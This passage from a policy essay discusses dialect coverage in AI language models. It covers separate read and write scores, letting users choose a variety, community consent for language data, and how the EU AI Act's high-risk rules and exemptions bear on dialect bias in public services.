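A single score can hide the difference between how well a model reads a dialect and how well it writes it, so the two need separate scores. Platzgummer and colleagues describe a proposed "dialect fidelity" score for writing, meant to detect imitation dialect. Tests can also be too coarse. DialectBench, a test collection that covers 281 varieties, includes Bavarian but not South Tyrolean. Reporting the gap is still the most useful of the current proposals, because without it nobody can tell whether the other measures work. A government that pays for a model could already make this reporting a condition of the grant.

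### Letting users choose, and asking for consent

Letting users choose a variety makes the dispute over norms less bitter, because a Vallader speaker loses nothing when a neighbour selects Rumantsch Grischun. But it doesn't end the dispute, because someone still has to decide which varieties to offer. In Valencia, even adding the Norms of El Puig would look like taking a side. Asking new users which variety they want when they first open the chatbot would at least spare them a search through the settings.

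*A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI* announces guidance from the Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI), which campaigns for a multilingual internet. The guidance encourages communities to set their own goals and to protect ownership, consent and governance of their language data. The coalition still has to turn the framework into a usable toolkit. Smart and colleagues, about half of whom work at Google Research, also warn against collecting data in a way that repeats colonial exploitation.

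Individual consent is simple in principle because each speaker can agree to or refuse a recording, but community consent requires deciding who may speak for everyone. A tribe with elected leaders can decide this more easily than Romansh speakers can, though even in a tribe, a dissenter may want to share recordings that the leaders want to withhold.

A strict consent rule would probably also make a project's corpus more official and more standard. Official documents are easy to use without asking anyone, but much of the non-standard writing that a project can collect comes from social media, as in the BERnaT experiment, and the project would have to drop every text whose writer hadn't agreed. The best remedy is to ask people for dialect material directly, as Te Hiku did for Māori speech. Platzgummer and colleagues suggest that civil society groups do this through platforms such as Mozilla's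 Common Voice, which collects recordings from volunteers.

Too much control also has drawbacks. The same researchers complain that data on the smaller Kurdish varieties often remains private or unpublished. Others can't build on it, so nobody invests, and there is even less data to share. A licence like Te Hiku's is a reasonable compromise because it lets researchers use the data on stated terms, though deciding on each request takes staff that many communities don't have.

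### What the EU AI Act requires

Platzgummer and colleagues see a "legal hook" in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. They argue that a system used in public administration may violate the right to non-discrimination if it fails to understand people because they use a non-standard variety. They expected the relevant rules to apply in 2026.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main duties for "high-risk" uses listed in the Act's third annex from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The list includes certain uses in education and public services. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but if it is a high-risk system intended for public authorities, its provider and users must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

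The European Commission's *Article 10*, in its current wording, requires training and test data for high-risk systems to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and suited to the place and setting of use. Developers must also check for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. A benefits system for rural Bizkaia that had never processed any western Basque would be hard to defend under this wording, but the article doesn't mention dialects. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on language or membership of a national minority, and a court would have to decide whether that covers a dialect of a language the system otherwise handles.

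A bigger limitation is that many language tools aren't high-risk at all. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples:

| Use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Recommends whether a person should get unemployment benefit | Yes |
| Ranks emergency calls by urgency | Yes |
| Transcribes emergency calls without ranking them | No |
| Translates applications for public assistance | No, under an exemption |
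| Transcribes and summarises an interview, with an official present who can check it | No, under an exemption |
| Suggests suitable public support services and fills in forms, without judging eligibility | No |

The Commission exempts translation on the grounds that it doesn't decide who is eligible. This is less convincing for a minority language, because an official who doesn't know the language can't easily notice when a program misreads a dialect verb and changes the meaning of an application. The Commission's example concerns applications in a foreign language. Basque is not a foreign language in Spain, but the same reasoning would probably apply.

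The European Commission's *AI Act* overview also lists exam scoring among the high-risk uses. A program that marked pupils down for dialect forms could fall under the bias rules, though an exam in standard Basque may legitimately test the standard. A general chatbot that helps with homework would probably not count as high-risk, even if it taught thousands of pupils that their grandparents' dialect words were wrong.

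Two other provisions could help a little. The amended Act lets developers and users of AI systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct serious bias, but it explicitly creates no duty to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk group. Public bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can also ask, through the authority that supervises the market, for documents that the Act requires. Such a body could find out whether a benefits system had been tested in dialect, but it would learn little if the developer never measured how the system's performance differed between dialect and the standard language.

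The AI Act covers public services in Spain and Ireland, but it does not govern how the Swiss, Welsh or Chinese authorities use AI at home. For most of these models, governments could more practically require dialect tests in their contracts with developers than through the Act, and they could do so before December 2027.
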